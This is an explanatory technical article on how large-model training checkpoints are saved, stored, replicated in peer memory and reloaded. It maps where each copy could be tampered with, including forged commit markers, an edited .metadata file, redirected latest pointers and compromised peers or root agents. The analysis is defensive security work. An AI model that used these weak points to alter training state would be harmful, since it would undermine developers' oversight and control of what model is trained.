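# Protecting AI training checkpoints from tampering in storage and in peer memory

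## What a training checkpoint contains and why runs reload it

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a machine-learning training run needs to continue from a given step. Developers train large language models for weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. In a cluster of that size, some part fails every few hours. After a failure, software restarts the job from a recent checkpoint, which engineers call resuming, and the run loses only the work done since the last save.

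Between a save and a resume, a checkpoint is ordinary data stored in a machine's memory, on a local disk, in a shared file system or with a cloud provider. Anyone who can change the copy that the job loads can change the model without access to the training code or the training text. Protecting checkpoints therefore involves cryptography as well as keeping track of which copies exist and who can write to them.

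### The saved state

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. At each training step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the network and compute a gradient for every weight, which is how fast the prediction error would grow if that weight grew a little. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. Using the finished model requires little more than the weights, but continuing the training requires more because Adam, the usual optimizer for large models, uses the history of the gradients as well as the latest one.

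For each weight $w$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square. At step $t$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are slightly below 1, so the influence of old gradients fades slowly, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, by an amount that depends on the step number. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the overall size of the step. A job that reloaded the weights but reset $m$ and $v$ to zero would update the weights differently than the stopped job would have. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a study of checkpointing software, treats the optimizer state as essential to a restart and finds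 that it makes up most of the checkpoint's bytes.

Training software keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of the weights because the 16-bit numbers GPUs use for much of the arithmetic are too coarse to accumulate small changes. In the common bfloat16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adam's steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, which peaked at 0.00008 in Meta's run for its 405-billion-parameter model, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Adding a step that small to a 16-bit weight of 1 leaves it at 1. The software therefore applies the updates to the 32-bit copy and derives the 16-bit weights from it.

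The remaining items are small. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, itemize a checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI. The master weights and the two averages fill practically all of its 2.0 TB. Everything else fits in some 40 MB: counters for steps and tokens, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generators, the configuration, and a few recent losses and gradient norms. (Data loaders can need more room. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) mentions about 1 GB of loader state, mostly buffered text, for a loader with four worker processes.)

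Those megabytes strongly affect training despite their small size. Meta's learning rate rose for 8,000 steps, then fell on a schedule to a hundredth of its peak, so a job that resumed late in training with an early step number could use a learning rate up to a hundred times too high. A wrong data position makes the run repeat or skip text. Without the random-number state, which determines any later random choices, a resumed run may not reproduce the one that stopped. A protection scheme that covered only the large arrays of numbers would leave these smaller values open to tampering.

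Developers also export copies that contain only the weights, for testing or for serving users. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training system in which such an export took about 225 GB, while the checkpoint for resuming training took 923 GB.

### How large a checkpoint is

Take a model of 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs in 2,048 machines of eight GPUs each. Suppose that the checkpoint includes the 16-bit weights as well as the 32-bit state:

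| Saved for each parameter | Bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| 32-bit master weight | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Sum | 14 | 5.67 TB |

Each process in the job saves its own part of the checkpoint, called a shard. A process is identified by a number, its "rank", and is usually tied to one GPU. If the checkpoint is divided evenly, each GPU's share is about 346 MB and each machine's is 2.77 GB.

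*FastPersist* (2024) also uses the rule of 14 bytes per parameter, and actual checkpoints are close to that size. Tao and colleagues save 12 bytes per parameter because their software rebuilds the 16-bit weights after loading, which would shrink the example checkpoint to 4.86 TB. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of a 102-billion-parameter model trained on a 504-GPU cluster, reports checkpoints of about 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.7 TB for a model of 501.3 billion parameters, or 15.4 bytes per parameter. The example's even division is less realistic than its total size, since Meta's GPUs each saved between 1 MB and 4 GB.

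### Where it goes

A checkpoint has to outlive the machines that produced it, so most runs put it in shared storage. A parallel file system spreads files over many servers and appears on every machine in the cluster as a local directory. Meta's file system, Tectonic, gave the Llama 3 run 240 PB of storage on 7,500 servers and could sustain 2 TB per second. At that rate, the 5.67 TB checkpoint in the example would take just under three seconds to write if nothing else were using the system. An object store, such as Amazon S3, keeps whole files under names in containers called buckets, and programs reach it through a web interface. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2*, a manual for software that runs training jobs on shared clusters, describes both options. With a mounted volume, all the training processes write to one shared directory.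 With object storage, they save to local disk first and upload while training continues (an asynchronous save). The two options also control write access differently, which matters for protecting the data. A file system grants write access to machines and user accounts, while an object store grants it to whoever holds the access credentials.

### Why reloading is routine

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning the GPUs exchange results at every step and none can continue without the others. One failed GPU therefore usually stops the whole job. Over 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta recorded 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

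Newer runs are also interrupted often. Reflection trained Beam in 2026 on 6,144 GPUs and recovered 103 times in 21.9 days, about once every five hours. Lablup measured 56.2 hours between failures on its much smaller cluster. Llama 3 had one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, Reflection had about one per 30,000, and Lablup had about one per 27,000. The three counts do not all use the same definition of failure (Lablup's includes jobs that operators stopped themselves), so they are poor evidence that newer hardware is less reliable, but they do show failure rates in the same range across very different clusters.

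Failures become more frequent as training runs use more GPUs. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* extrapolates from the Llama 3 rate to one failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate one every 18 minutes at that scale from Meta's production data.

The failure rate also determines how often a run should save. If each save costs $c$ hours of training time, each GPU fails at rate $\lambda$ per hour, and there are $g$ GPUs, then saving every $t$ hours wastes a fraction of the time equal to

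$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{g\lambda t}{2}$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which on average happen halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2c/(g\lambda)}$. For the Llama 3 run, with about 2.5 seconds per save, Epoch AI gets an optimal interval of 4 minutes and a loss of 2.1%. Actual intervals vary a good deal. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes saves that were typically 5 minutes apart. The run that Lablup studied saved every 2.2 hours during its main phase, three times the optimal interval from the formula. In a later phase of Beam's training, Reflection wrote a 14.5 TB checkpoint every two steps.

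A run loads only a small share of the checkpoints it saves. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints and 23 abnormal terminations in 55 days. But nobody knows at the time of saving which checkpoint the next failure will require, so every one of them needs protection from tampering. People also rarely watch the reload. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in those 54 days, and automation handled the rest. In the reinforcement-learning phase of Beam's training, 89 of 99 recorded failures were resolved without human help. Red Hat's software checks the bucket at startup, downloads the latest valid checkpoint and resumes from it. Without other checks, an altered checkpoint in the right place would enter the run through the same automatic process.

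### Corruption that nobody intended

Hardware can also damage a model without any attacker. Silent data corruption is an accidental hardware error that changes data or results without raising an alarm. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which ran training on machines with real defects, reports that it usually comes from latent flaws that appear only under certain conditions or after long wear. It can get past the error-correcting codes built into memory (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). Some of the resulting errors fade as training proceeds, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage (*TrainSDC*, 2026).

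Meta attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3 training to silent corruption. In a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, to silent corruption or other numerical faults, and traced them to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case the damage was 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

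If a faulty GPU miscalculates those 32 parameters and the job then saves its state, the checkpoint is a faithful copy of a damaged model. Comparing the saved and loaded data will not reveal the error. Finding it requires repeating the computation or closely monitoring the training. Tampering, by contrast, changes the checkpoint after it is saved, and the person doing it can choose which numbers to change, keep the changes small, and try to defeat any check. Protecting a stored checkpoint therefore only involves verifying that the state a run loads is the state it saved.

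### Four ways to detect a change

A checksum is a short value computed from the data and stored or sent with it. The *error detection code* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes such codes as redundant bits designed to detect unintentional changes. CRC-32, a common checksum, will catch a flipped bit on a disk, but it doesn't protect against deliberate tampering because its formula is public. An attacker who has altered a file can choose four more bytes so that the file produces its original checksum.

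A cryptographic hash function closes that gap. It turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output called a digest (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). NIST requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen digest, or two different inputs that produce the same one. If one bit of a 2.77 GB shard changes, its digest changes too, and an attacker cannot feasibly adjust the rest of the file to restore the old digest. But hashing involves no secret, so an attacker who can rewrite both the shard and the digest stored beside it can compute a new digest that matches. A hash reliably detects tampering only if the machine doing the check gets the original digest from somewhere the attacker cannot write.

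A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key to the calculation. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry defines it as a cryptographic checksum that uses a symmetric key to detect both accidental and intentional modifications. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid code for altered data, even with full control of the storage. But because the key is symmetric, meaning that the same key makes and checks the code, every machine that can check a code can also forge one. If all 2,048 machines in the example hold the key so that each can verify its own shard, an intruder on any one of them can authenticate a false shard for any other.

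A digital signature uses two keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key can only check them, so all 2,048 machines can hold the public key without being able to forge signatures. This protects against changes by anyone who lacks the private key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterward. If someone altered the data before it was signed, on its way out of GPU memory, it would still receive a valid signature.

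## Where a checkpoint sits between the GPU and permanent storage

Saving a checkpoint from GPU memory to permanent storage creates several temporary copies, and a change to any of them can end up in storage. A list of these copies should show how long each exists, which accounts and processes can write to it, and what the software checks before passing the data on. Asynchronous saves, which leave most of the work to a background process, create the most copies.

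### GPU memory and the host buffer

Training has to stop briefly at the start of a save while the software copies the weights from GPU memory to host memory, the ordinary memory next to the machine's CPUs. If the GPUs kept updating the weights during the copy, the checkpoint would mix numbers from different steps. *Asynchronous Checkpointing*, a guide to Google's Orbax library for saving models, gives this reason for the pause. The software then writes the host copy to a disk or over a network, which is the slow part of the save.

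This division is older than today's large language models. *Check-N-Run* (2020), a checkpointing system for recommendation models, stopped training on 128 GPUs for less than 7 seconds to make the copy and left the writing to background processes. Pauses now range from under a second to more than ten. In a production run of a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, *ByteCheckpoint* paused training for 0.59 seconds per save, and the whole save took 51 seconds. Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Orbax*, tested a model of the same size on 64 GPUs and measured a median pause of 12.8 seconds, followed by 173 seconds of background writing. PyTorch's own checkpointing software paused for 7.9 seconds and then wrote for 595. (Those 64 GPUs had 2.56 TB of memory between them, so the test checkpoint must have been smaller than the example's 5.67 TB.)

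The copy often goes into pinned memory, which the operating system does not move or swap to disk, so the GPU can transfer data into it directly. In the example, each machine's buffers hold 2.77 GB. PyTorch has an option, off by default, to keep the buffer and reuse it for the next save. The old contents then stay in memory, but changing them after the writer has finished does not affect the checkpoint.

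The operating system keeps other users' programs out of a process's memory, but the machine's administrator account (root) can still access it. Other programs under the same user account can too, unless the system restricts debugging tools. During the pause, Orbax runs some quick checks to catch common mistakes, such as a target that already exists, but these checks don't protect the numbers in the buffer.

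### The background writer

A separate process often writes the checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Async Checkpointing* describes two ways to create one in its Resiliency Extension, an add-on for PyTorch. The older way forks a temporary process for each save. A forked process begins as a copy of its parent, including any passwords or signing keys in the parent's memory. NVIDIA has deprecated this method, according to its *Usage guide*. The default is now a persistent process that starts once, as a fresh program, and handles successive save requests.

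Each request gives the persistent writer handles to the weights in GPU memory, and the writer copies the weights to host memory while the training process waits. If it uploads to an object store, it also needs credentials for the store. It is meant to run as long as the job does, so an intruder who controlled it could alter every later checkpoint without changing the training code.

In NVIDIA's source code for the writer, each worker returns either a list of results or an error, and the save fails if there is an error or the number of results is wrong. NVIDIA's coordination code shows that the software then adds up one integer from each rank and finalizes the checkpoint only when the total is zero, which means that no rank is still writing. A writer that had stored false weights would contribute the same zero as one that had stored the right ones.

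### Files on the local machine

Some systems save checkpoint files on the training machine before sending them to shared storage. *ByteCheckpoint* writes them to `/dev/shm`, a directory that Linux keeps in memory, and uploads them from there. The data is still in the machine's memory, but because it is now stored as a file, any program with write permission can change it.

Kubeflow Trainer also saves checkpoints locally before uploading them to S3. It runs jobs in pods, which are groups of containers that the cluster software Kubernetes starts and stops together. According to Red Hat's 2026 guide, Trainer moves each finished checkpoint from a pod's scratch directory to a staging directory, and a background thread uploads the newest first. That order suits recovery, but older checkpoints wait longest when uploads fall behind. Trainer also keeps a set number of recent checkpoints locally (two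 in the guide's example).

Temporary files are easy to overlook when listing where a checkpoint sits on its way to permanent storage. When the target is a web address, a function in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.checkpoint* writes a temporary file on the local machine, flushes it to disk and then uploads it.

A run can also resume directly from local files. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, the manual for its Megatron Bridge training software, describes local checkpoints on solid-state drives or RAM disks, which the software can also copy to other machines. When a job resumes, the software compares the local checkpoints with those in shared storage and loads the latest valid one. Locking down the shared storage would not protect a run that resumed from an altered local file.

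### The gap between checking and using

Suppose a program checks a shard on the local disk, finds it correct and uploads it three minutes later. If someone changes the file during those three minutes, the program uploads the altered version. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Asynchronous saving lengthens the gap because it copies the whole shard to host memory, 346 MB per GPU in the example, before writing any of it. The last piece then waits for all the others to be written. In tests by Gaffney and colleagues, that wait could be almost three minutes with Orbax and ten with PyTorch. In a synchronous save, PyTorch by default copies only about 10 MB per thread from the GPU ahead of what it is writing, so each piece spends little time in host memory.

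The wait can be much longer in NeMo AutoModel, another NVIDIA training package, which "publishes" a checkpoint by making it available for resuming training. According to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the package publishes a synchronous save before training continues, but an asynchronous save only when the next save begins or the job shuts down cleanly. A run that saved every 2.2 hours, like the one Lablup studied, could leave finished files unpublished for almost that long. NVIDIA doesn't describe any check of the files' contents before publication.

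The gap also exists when a job loads a checkpoint from storage. If the job verifies the files in a bucket and then downloads them, it loads a copy it has not checked.

### Shared storage

In Orbax, each machine writes to its own subdirectory so that thousands of machines don't have to coordinate every write. One primary machine then reads the descriptions of all the shards and writes a merged index that refers to the original files. At this point, Orbax can check that the machines' descriptions match on the shapes of arrays, shards and stored chunks. Altered weights would pass that check as long as their shapes stayed the same.

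A job's processes normally share one user account, so any of the 2,048 machines in the example could overwrite the others' shards, even if the shards are in separate subdirectories. The same goes for the pods on Red Hat's shared volume. With S3, the software reads the credentials from a Kubernetes secret and injects them into the pods. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's usage guide takes them from environment variables instead. Unless the bucket's policy restricts where requests may come from, anyone who copies those credentials can write to the bucket from outside the cluster.

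Red Hat's sample code also does not check the store's security certificate. Turning the check off is meant for private stores with self-signed certificates, and the guide recommends leaving it on for Amazon's S3. With the check off, an attacker on the network path could pose as the store and alter the data in transit.

A synchronization service is another process that can change stored checkpoints. SageMaker, Amazon's managed training service, copies new checkpoints from a directory in the training container to a folder in S3. According to AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI*, it also syncs deletions, so a program in the container can delete the S3 copy without S3 credentials if it has permission to delete the local file. SageMaker copies the S3 folder into the container only when the job starts. If someone added a false checkpoint to the folder during training, the running job would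 not receive it, but the next job to use that folder would.

Copies in shared storage usually last the longest. Red Hat's software never deletes old checkpoints from S3. ByteDance, the company behind *ByteCheckpoint*, keeps all of its checkpoints to trace problems later. It moves older ones from solid-state drives to hard disks and redirects the original paths, so the same path can lead to a newer physical copy. ByteDance's evaluation jobs also download new checkpoints soon after each save, which requires read access but not write access.

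### Commit markers

If each rank in the example saves one file, a checkpoint has 16,384 files, and a failure can interrupt the save after any of them. A restarting job therefore has to recognize incomplete checkpoints. On a file system, software can write everything under a temporary directory name and rename the directory at the end. *SquirrelFS* (2024), a study of file systems that survive crashes, describes a design in which a crash during a rename leaves either the old name or the new one, whereas an older technique, soft updates, could leave both.

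Object stores often lack a true rename. A "directory" in such a store is usually a prefix shared by many object names, so renaming a checkpoint means copying every object to a new name and deleting the original. A crash partway through could leave the checkpoint split between two names. Software for these stores therefore writes the shards under their final names and then adds a commit marker, a small file whose presence means the checkpoint is complete.

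Orbax's source code supports both methods. Its marker is a "commit_success" file containing one line of text, and when Orbax validates a finished checkpoint of this type, it checks only that the file exists. PyTorch's marker is a file called `.metadata`, which records which file holds each saved array, and the array's position and length in that file. PyTorch writes `.metadata` last, under a temporary name, and then renames it. The Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.checkpoint.manager* treats a checkpoint as complete once `.metadata` exists.

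NeMo AutoModel instead marks a directory as in progress at the start and clears the mark when it publishes the checkpoint. A resuming job skips marked directories, and the next save of the same step deletes and replaces them. NeMo never overwrites a published checkpoint, so if a run resumes from an older checkpoint and reaches a step that already has a published one, the save fails with an error. PyTorch 2.7 by default gives a warning and overwrites the existing checkpoint. NeMo's rule prevents accidents within NeMo, but it doesn't stop another program with write access to the directory from overwriting a checkpoint. The in-progress marker is also unavailable on object storage.

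### Latest pointers

A restarting job also has to choose among the complete checkpoints. Megatron Bridge reads a tracker file, `latest_train_state.pt`, unless the operator specifies a step. NeMo AutoModel maintains LATEST, a symbolic link (a file-system entry that redirects to another path). When NeMo saves its main data to object storage, the link stays in the local training environment, so the link and the data need separate protection.

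Early pointers were simple. In an old version of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM archived at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the pointer is a text file with a step number. The software accepts any positive whole number or the word "release". In another revision in the same archive, if the ranks read different numbers, the software prints a warning and uses the highest. If the machines read separate copies of the file, one false copy with a higher number could determine which checkpoint the entire job loads.

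Because these files are tiny, operators may protect them less carefully than the data. An object store can grant write access by object name, so a team might lock the shards but let a monitoring script update the pointer to the latest checkpoint. Anyone who took over the script's account could make the job load an older checkpoint or, if the software accepts any path, files from a directory they control.

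An attacker with write access to the commit marker can also delete it to hide a good checkpoint, or create one to make an interrupted save look finished. In NeMo, marking the newest checkpoint as in progress would make a resuming job fall back to the previous one. If Megatron Bridge finds no checkpoint, by default it starts from random weights instead of exiting. PyTorch's `.metadata` file gives an attacker even more control because it determines where the loader looks for each array. An attacker could edit it to swap two arrays of the same size without changing any shard. PyTorch also reads this file with pickle, a Python format that can run code during loading.

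On Linux, permission to rename or delete a file generally depends on the directory that contains it. Someone who can write to a checkpoint's parent directory can usually rename the finished checkpoint and put another in its place, even if every file inside is read-only. The parent directory, the markers and the pointers therefore all need write permissions at least as strict as those on the shards.

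### Crashes and attackers

Commit markers and renames provide crash consistency, which means that a failure at any moment leaves the job with a complete checkpoint to load and a way to recognize incomplete ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) argues that at large scale, incomplete saves are the expected outcome. If each of $K$ parts reaches storage independently with probability $q$, the probability that some parts arrive and others don't is

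$$1 - q^K - (1-q)^K$$

With 2,048 machines and $q = 0.999$, this is 87%. But the result depends heavily on $q$, and real failures are not independent. The Llama 3 run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. At that rate, a failure would interrupt only about 1.6% of saves lasting 173 seconds, which is still often enough for a long run to need commit markers.

A crash only stops a write at an arbitrary point, but an attacker with write access can choose new values for the weights and create a marker to match them. The attacker can also wait for the real marker to appear and then change a shard. The marker remains valid because it doesn't depend on the values of the weights. Loading adds little protection. PyTorch checks that each array has the expected size, and Megatron Bridge by default accepts entries that the model doesn't expect.

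The word "integrity" can be misleading here. The integrity check in *ByteCheckpoint* confirms that all the workers have finished, but does not detect later changes. A leftover comment in Orbax's public code mentions options for "checkpoint signing and integrity verification". The function it describes accepts no such options, though Google may have a version that does.

The table gives typical answers for an asynchronous save. For another cluster, the job's logs show the times, and the actual accounts, mounts and storage policies show the write permissions.

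| Copy | How long it exists | Who can write to it | What the software checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Until the next training step changes it | Training process, processes with a handle to the memory, root | Nothing about the values |
| Pinned host buffer | Seconds to minutes, or until the next save if the software reuses it | Training or writer process, root, sometimes other programs of the same user | The copy has finished |
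| Background writer's memory | One save if forked; the process lasts the whole job if persistent | Writer process, root, sometimes other programs of the same user | No errors, the right number of results, all ranks finished |
| RAM disk or local disk | Until upload or cleanup | Programs with file permission, containers that mount the directory, root | The upload reported no error |
| Parallel file system | Until cleanup, often the whole run or longer | Accounts with write access on any machine that mounts it, storage administrators | In some systems, array shapes agree |
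| Object store | Until a cleanup rule or a synchronized deletion removes it | Anyone with write credentials, synchronization services, storage administrators | In some systems, array shapes agree |
| Commit marker | As long as the checkpoint | Accounts that can write to the checkpoint's directory or object names | The marker exists, or the in-progress mark is gone |
| Latest pointer | Until the next completed save | Accounts that can write to the top directory or the pointer's name | The target exists and looks complete |
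| Copy downloaded for a resume | From the download until cleanup | Programs with file permission on that machine, root | Array names and sizes |

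## Copies kept in the memory of other machines

Reading a checkpoint from shared storage after a failure can take tens of minutes, so many training systems keep a copy of each machine's shard in the memory of another machine in the same job. These peer-memory replicas greatly shorten recovery, but they let one machine determine what another loads.

### How replication between machines works

*Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which is unrelated to Google's models of the same name, describes a design that researchers often compare later systems with. The design uses spare host memory. The Amazon machines in the paper's main tests had 1,152 GB of host memory, compared with 320 GB of GPU memory.

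Gemini divides the $N$ machines of a job into groups of $m$. Each machine keeps its own shard in host memory and sends a copy to the other $m-1$ machines in its group, so every shard has $m$ copies. If $m$ doesn't divide $N$ evenly, the leftover machines join the last group, where each machine sends its copies to the next machines around a ring.

With $m=2$, the 2,048 machines in the example form 1,024 pairs. Gemini keeps the last complete checkpoint while it receives the next one, so each machine needs room for two versions of two shards, or about 11.1 GB. Gemini sends the copies between GPUs in small pieces during gaps in the training traffic, and the receiving machine then moves each piece to host memory.

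Recovery uses the fastest copy that survives. If only the software crashed, every machine reloads its shard from its own memory. If a machine broke, its replacement takes over its rank and loads the shard from a surviving member of the group. If a whole group failed, every machine has to reload the older checkpoint from shared storage, because shards from different steps can't be combined. A coordinating program called the root agent runs on one of the training machines and directs the replacement to the right copy.

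### The chance that a copy survives

When machines are in pairs, the job can always recover from one failure without going to storage. Suppose that two machines fail at once and that every pair of machines is equally likely to be the one that fails. Whichever machine fails first, only one of the other $N-1$ is its partner, so the chance that every shard survives in memory is

$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}$$

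For 16 machines this is 14/15, or 93.3%. For the 2,048 machines in the example it is 99.95%. Wang and colleagues also give a lower bound for $k$ simultaneous failures, where $k$ is at least $m$:

$$P \ge 1 - \frac{N}{m}\cdot\frac{\binom{N-m}{k-m}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The last fraction is the chance that the failures include every machine in one particular group, and $N/m$ is the number of groups. With 16 machines in pairs and three failures, the result is 80.0%.

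Pairing machines also protects against double failures better than a ring in which each machine copies to the next. Of the six possible double failures among four machines, two destroy both copies of a shard if the machines are paired, and four do if they form a ring.

These figures assume that failures strike at random. If two partners share a rack and the rack loses power, both copies disappear.

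Wang and colleagues tested Gemini by training a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 machines with 128 GPUs. Each step took 62 seconds and each checkpoint took less than 3, so Gemini could save at every step without slowing the training. A replacement machine fetched its shard from a peer in under 3 seconds. Gemini cut the time lost per failure by a factor of more than 13 compared with saving to shared storage as often as the bandwidth allowed. That figure covers the lost work and the transfers but not the restart. Detecting the failure took 15 seconds, converting the memory copies to PyTorch's file format took 162, and warming up the job took 253. The whole interruption lasted about 7 minutes, or 12 if a machine had to be replaced.

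### Current systems

Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod, a service for large training clusters, can keep copies of checkpoints in the memory of other machines. According to AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*, a background program called the memory management daemon stores checkpoints in host memory across the cluster. The system copies them to adjacent machines and periodically saves one to S3. Sample code in AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* saves to memory every 10 steps and to S3 every 50. On that schedule, four out of five checkpoints exist only in memory, so S3 bucket settings cannot protect them.

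*Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025) describes Google Cloud's version, whose main component, the Replicator, runs on every machine. The training job saves to what looks like an ordinary local directory, and the Replicator copies the files to other machines and backs them up to Cloud Storage. It selects a "near" peer with a fast connection and a "far" one that is less likely to fail at the same time. On a job with 35,000 chips, the system raised goodput, the share of time spent computing useful new steps, by 6.59%.

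The job and the Replicator communicate through files on a shared RAM disk. According to Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*, the job writes its settings to a file there called `replicator.yaml`, which can list the peers that should receive copies. When the job restarts, the system puts links to the right shards on the same disk, and each worker loads whatever its link points to. A program with write access to that disk could therefore redirect a link without modifying any peer.

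According to *Multi-tier checkpointing*, a guide to Google's open-source training code MaxText, the Replicator restores the newest complete checkpoint by default and prefers copies inside the cluster to backups. The RAM disk keeps its contents after Kubernetes deletes the job's pods. If the latest checkpoints are "not trustworthy", an operator can force the job to load an older backup by creating a file in the backup directory.

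NVIDIA's local checkpointing software groups ranks into cliques. One setting determines the size of a clique and another the gap between its members' rank numbers. With eight GPUs per machine, a size of 2 and a gap of 8 would pair rank 0 with rank 8 on the next machine. A gap of 1 would pair rank 0 with rank 1 on the same machine, where one hardware failure could destroy both copies. When a job loads a checkpoint, the software uses the replicas to fill in any parts that a machine is missing.

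*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves full checkpoints less often and fills the gaps with compressed gradients, which it replays through the optimizer during recovery. Each rank copies its data to the matching rank on a neighboring machine in the same rack. This keeps transfers fast, but a rack failure, which is rare, would destroy both copies. In tests on 16 GPUs, TierCheck recovered from machine failures 1.8 to 3.5 times faster than the systems it was compared with.

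Each rank in TierCheck reports the step number of the newest full checkpoint it can recover, and the ranks restart from the lowest number reported. This rule prevents the job from choosing a checkpoint that some rank can't load, but a single compromised rank could send the whole job back to an older checkpoint by reporting a low number.

Some failures stop the training software but leave the hardware usable. For these, *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the model in GPU memory. A separate process, the state manager, owns the memory that holds the weights and optimizer state, so that memory survives when the training process crashes. A standby process then attaches to it and continues training. In the paper's tests, recovery took 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternative for each model.

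Leto also keeps parity data in host memory and can use it to rebuild GPU memory pages that the hardware reports as unreadable. This doesn't protect against tampering, because Leto uses the parity data only to replace lost pages, not to check readable ones for changes. Someone who altered the parity data could control what a rebuilt page contains.

### Recovery from a live copy

Some jobs can recover without a saved checkpoint. In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold the whole model and process different text, then combine their gradients. All the groups have the same weights after each step, so a replacement machine can copy what it needs from a group that is still running.

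When training its first Gemini models, Google kept redundant copies of the model state in memory and recovered from an intact copy after a hardware failure (*Gemini*, 2023). Periodic saves to storage would have wasted too much time at the scale of these training runs. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps, rose from 85% to 97% for the largest training job.

For its next generations, Google kept training running during repairs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that continues with fewer groups of chips after a local failure. This loses tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines had taken 10 minutes or more. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 93% goodput for the Gemini 2.5 training run, which was larger than the earlier run and spread over several data centers.

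A live copy of the optimizer state exists only if the groups duplicate it. Many large jobs split this state across the groups to save memory. The example does too, since it divides the checkpoint evenly among all the GPUs. For this reason, Kim and colleagues could test JIT-Ckpt, a recovery system that relies on live copies, on only two of their five models.

AWS sells recovery from healthy peers under the name "checkpointless training". According to AWS's *Special considerations*, HyperPod can't currently combine it with managed tiered checkpointing.

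### Control of a single peer

If each shard has two copies in memory and machine A fails, its replacement loads A's shard from machine B, which has the only copy left in memory. Whoever controls B decides what goes into the shard's 2.77 GB of weights and optimizer state, and the other 2,046 machines will train with the result.

The survival formulas count every surviving copy as good, so they don't account for tampering. Redundancy protects availability (the job can find a copy to load) but not integrity (the copy is unchanged). Extra replicas can make integrity harder to protect. With $m$ copies of each shard, any of $m-1$ peers might supply a false one, and an intruder on one machine has access to the shards of $m-1$ others.

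The intruder on B may have to wait a long time for A to fail. Spread evenly over 2,048 machines, the Llama 3 run's 419 unexpected interruptions come to about 0.2 per machine, so the chance that A fails during such a run is at most about one in five. (Many interruptions don't cost a machine its memory, which lowers the chance further.)

An intruder may not have to wait for machine A to fail. In the design by Wang and colleagues, each machine records its health in a shared database, and the root agent uses those records to arrange replacements. An intruder who could alter the records might get A replaced while it is still healthy. One who controlled the root agent could direct any replacement to a machine of their choice. The database and the root agent therefore need as much protection as the replicas.

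### Comparing copies

If two copies of a shard differ, something has changed at least one of them, but comparing them doesn't show which. With three copies, the software can take the version that two of them share. This works as long as the attacker controls only one copy. If all the machines run the same software with the same passwords, someone who breaks into one can probably break into another.

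Comparing copies after a failure requires more of them, because when A fails, its own copy is lost. A system that started with two copies then has only one and nothing to compare it with. A system that started with three can detect a difference between the remaining two but can't tell which is correct. Voting after a failure therefore requires four copies at the start. In the example, each additional copy takes 5.67 TB of memory across the cluster, or twice that if the system keeps two versions as Gemini does.

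Live data-parallel copies are an exception because training already keeps them. If a job has eight groups that each hold the full state and loses one, seven copies remain, and the replacement group can compare several before accepting any.

Messer and Kakurin write that when two machines save identical data because of data parallelism, Google's Replicator pairs them and has each verify the integrity of the other's data instead of copying it. They don't explain how the check works. If it relies on a value that the peer computes from its own data, a compromised peer could report the expected value and later supply different data.

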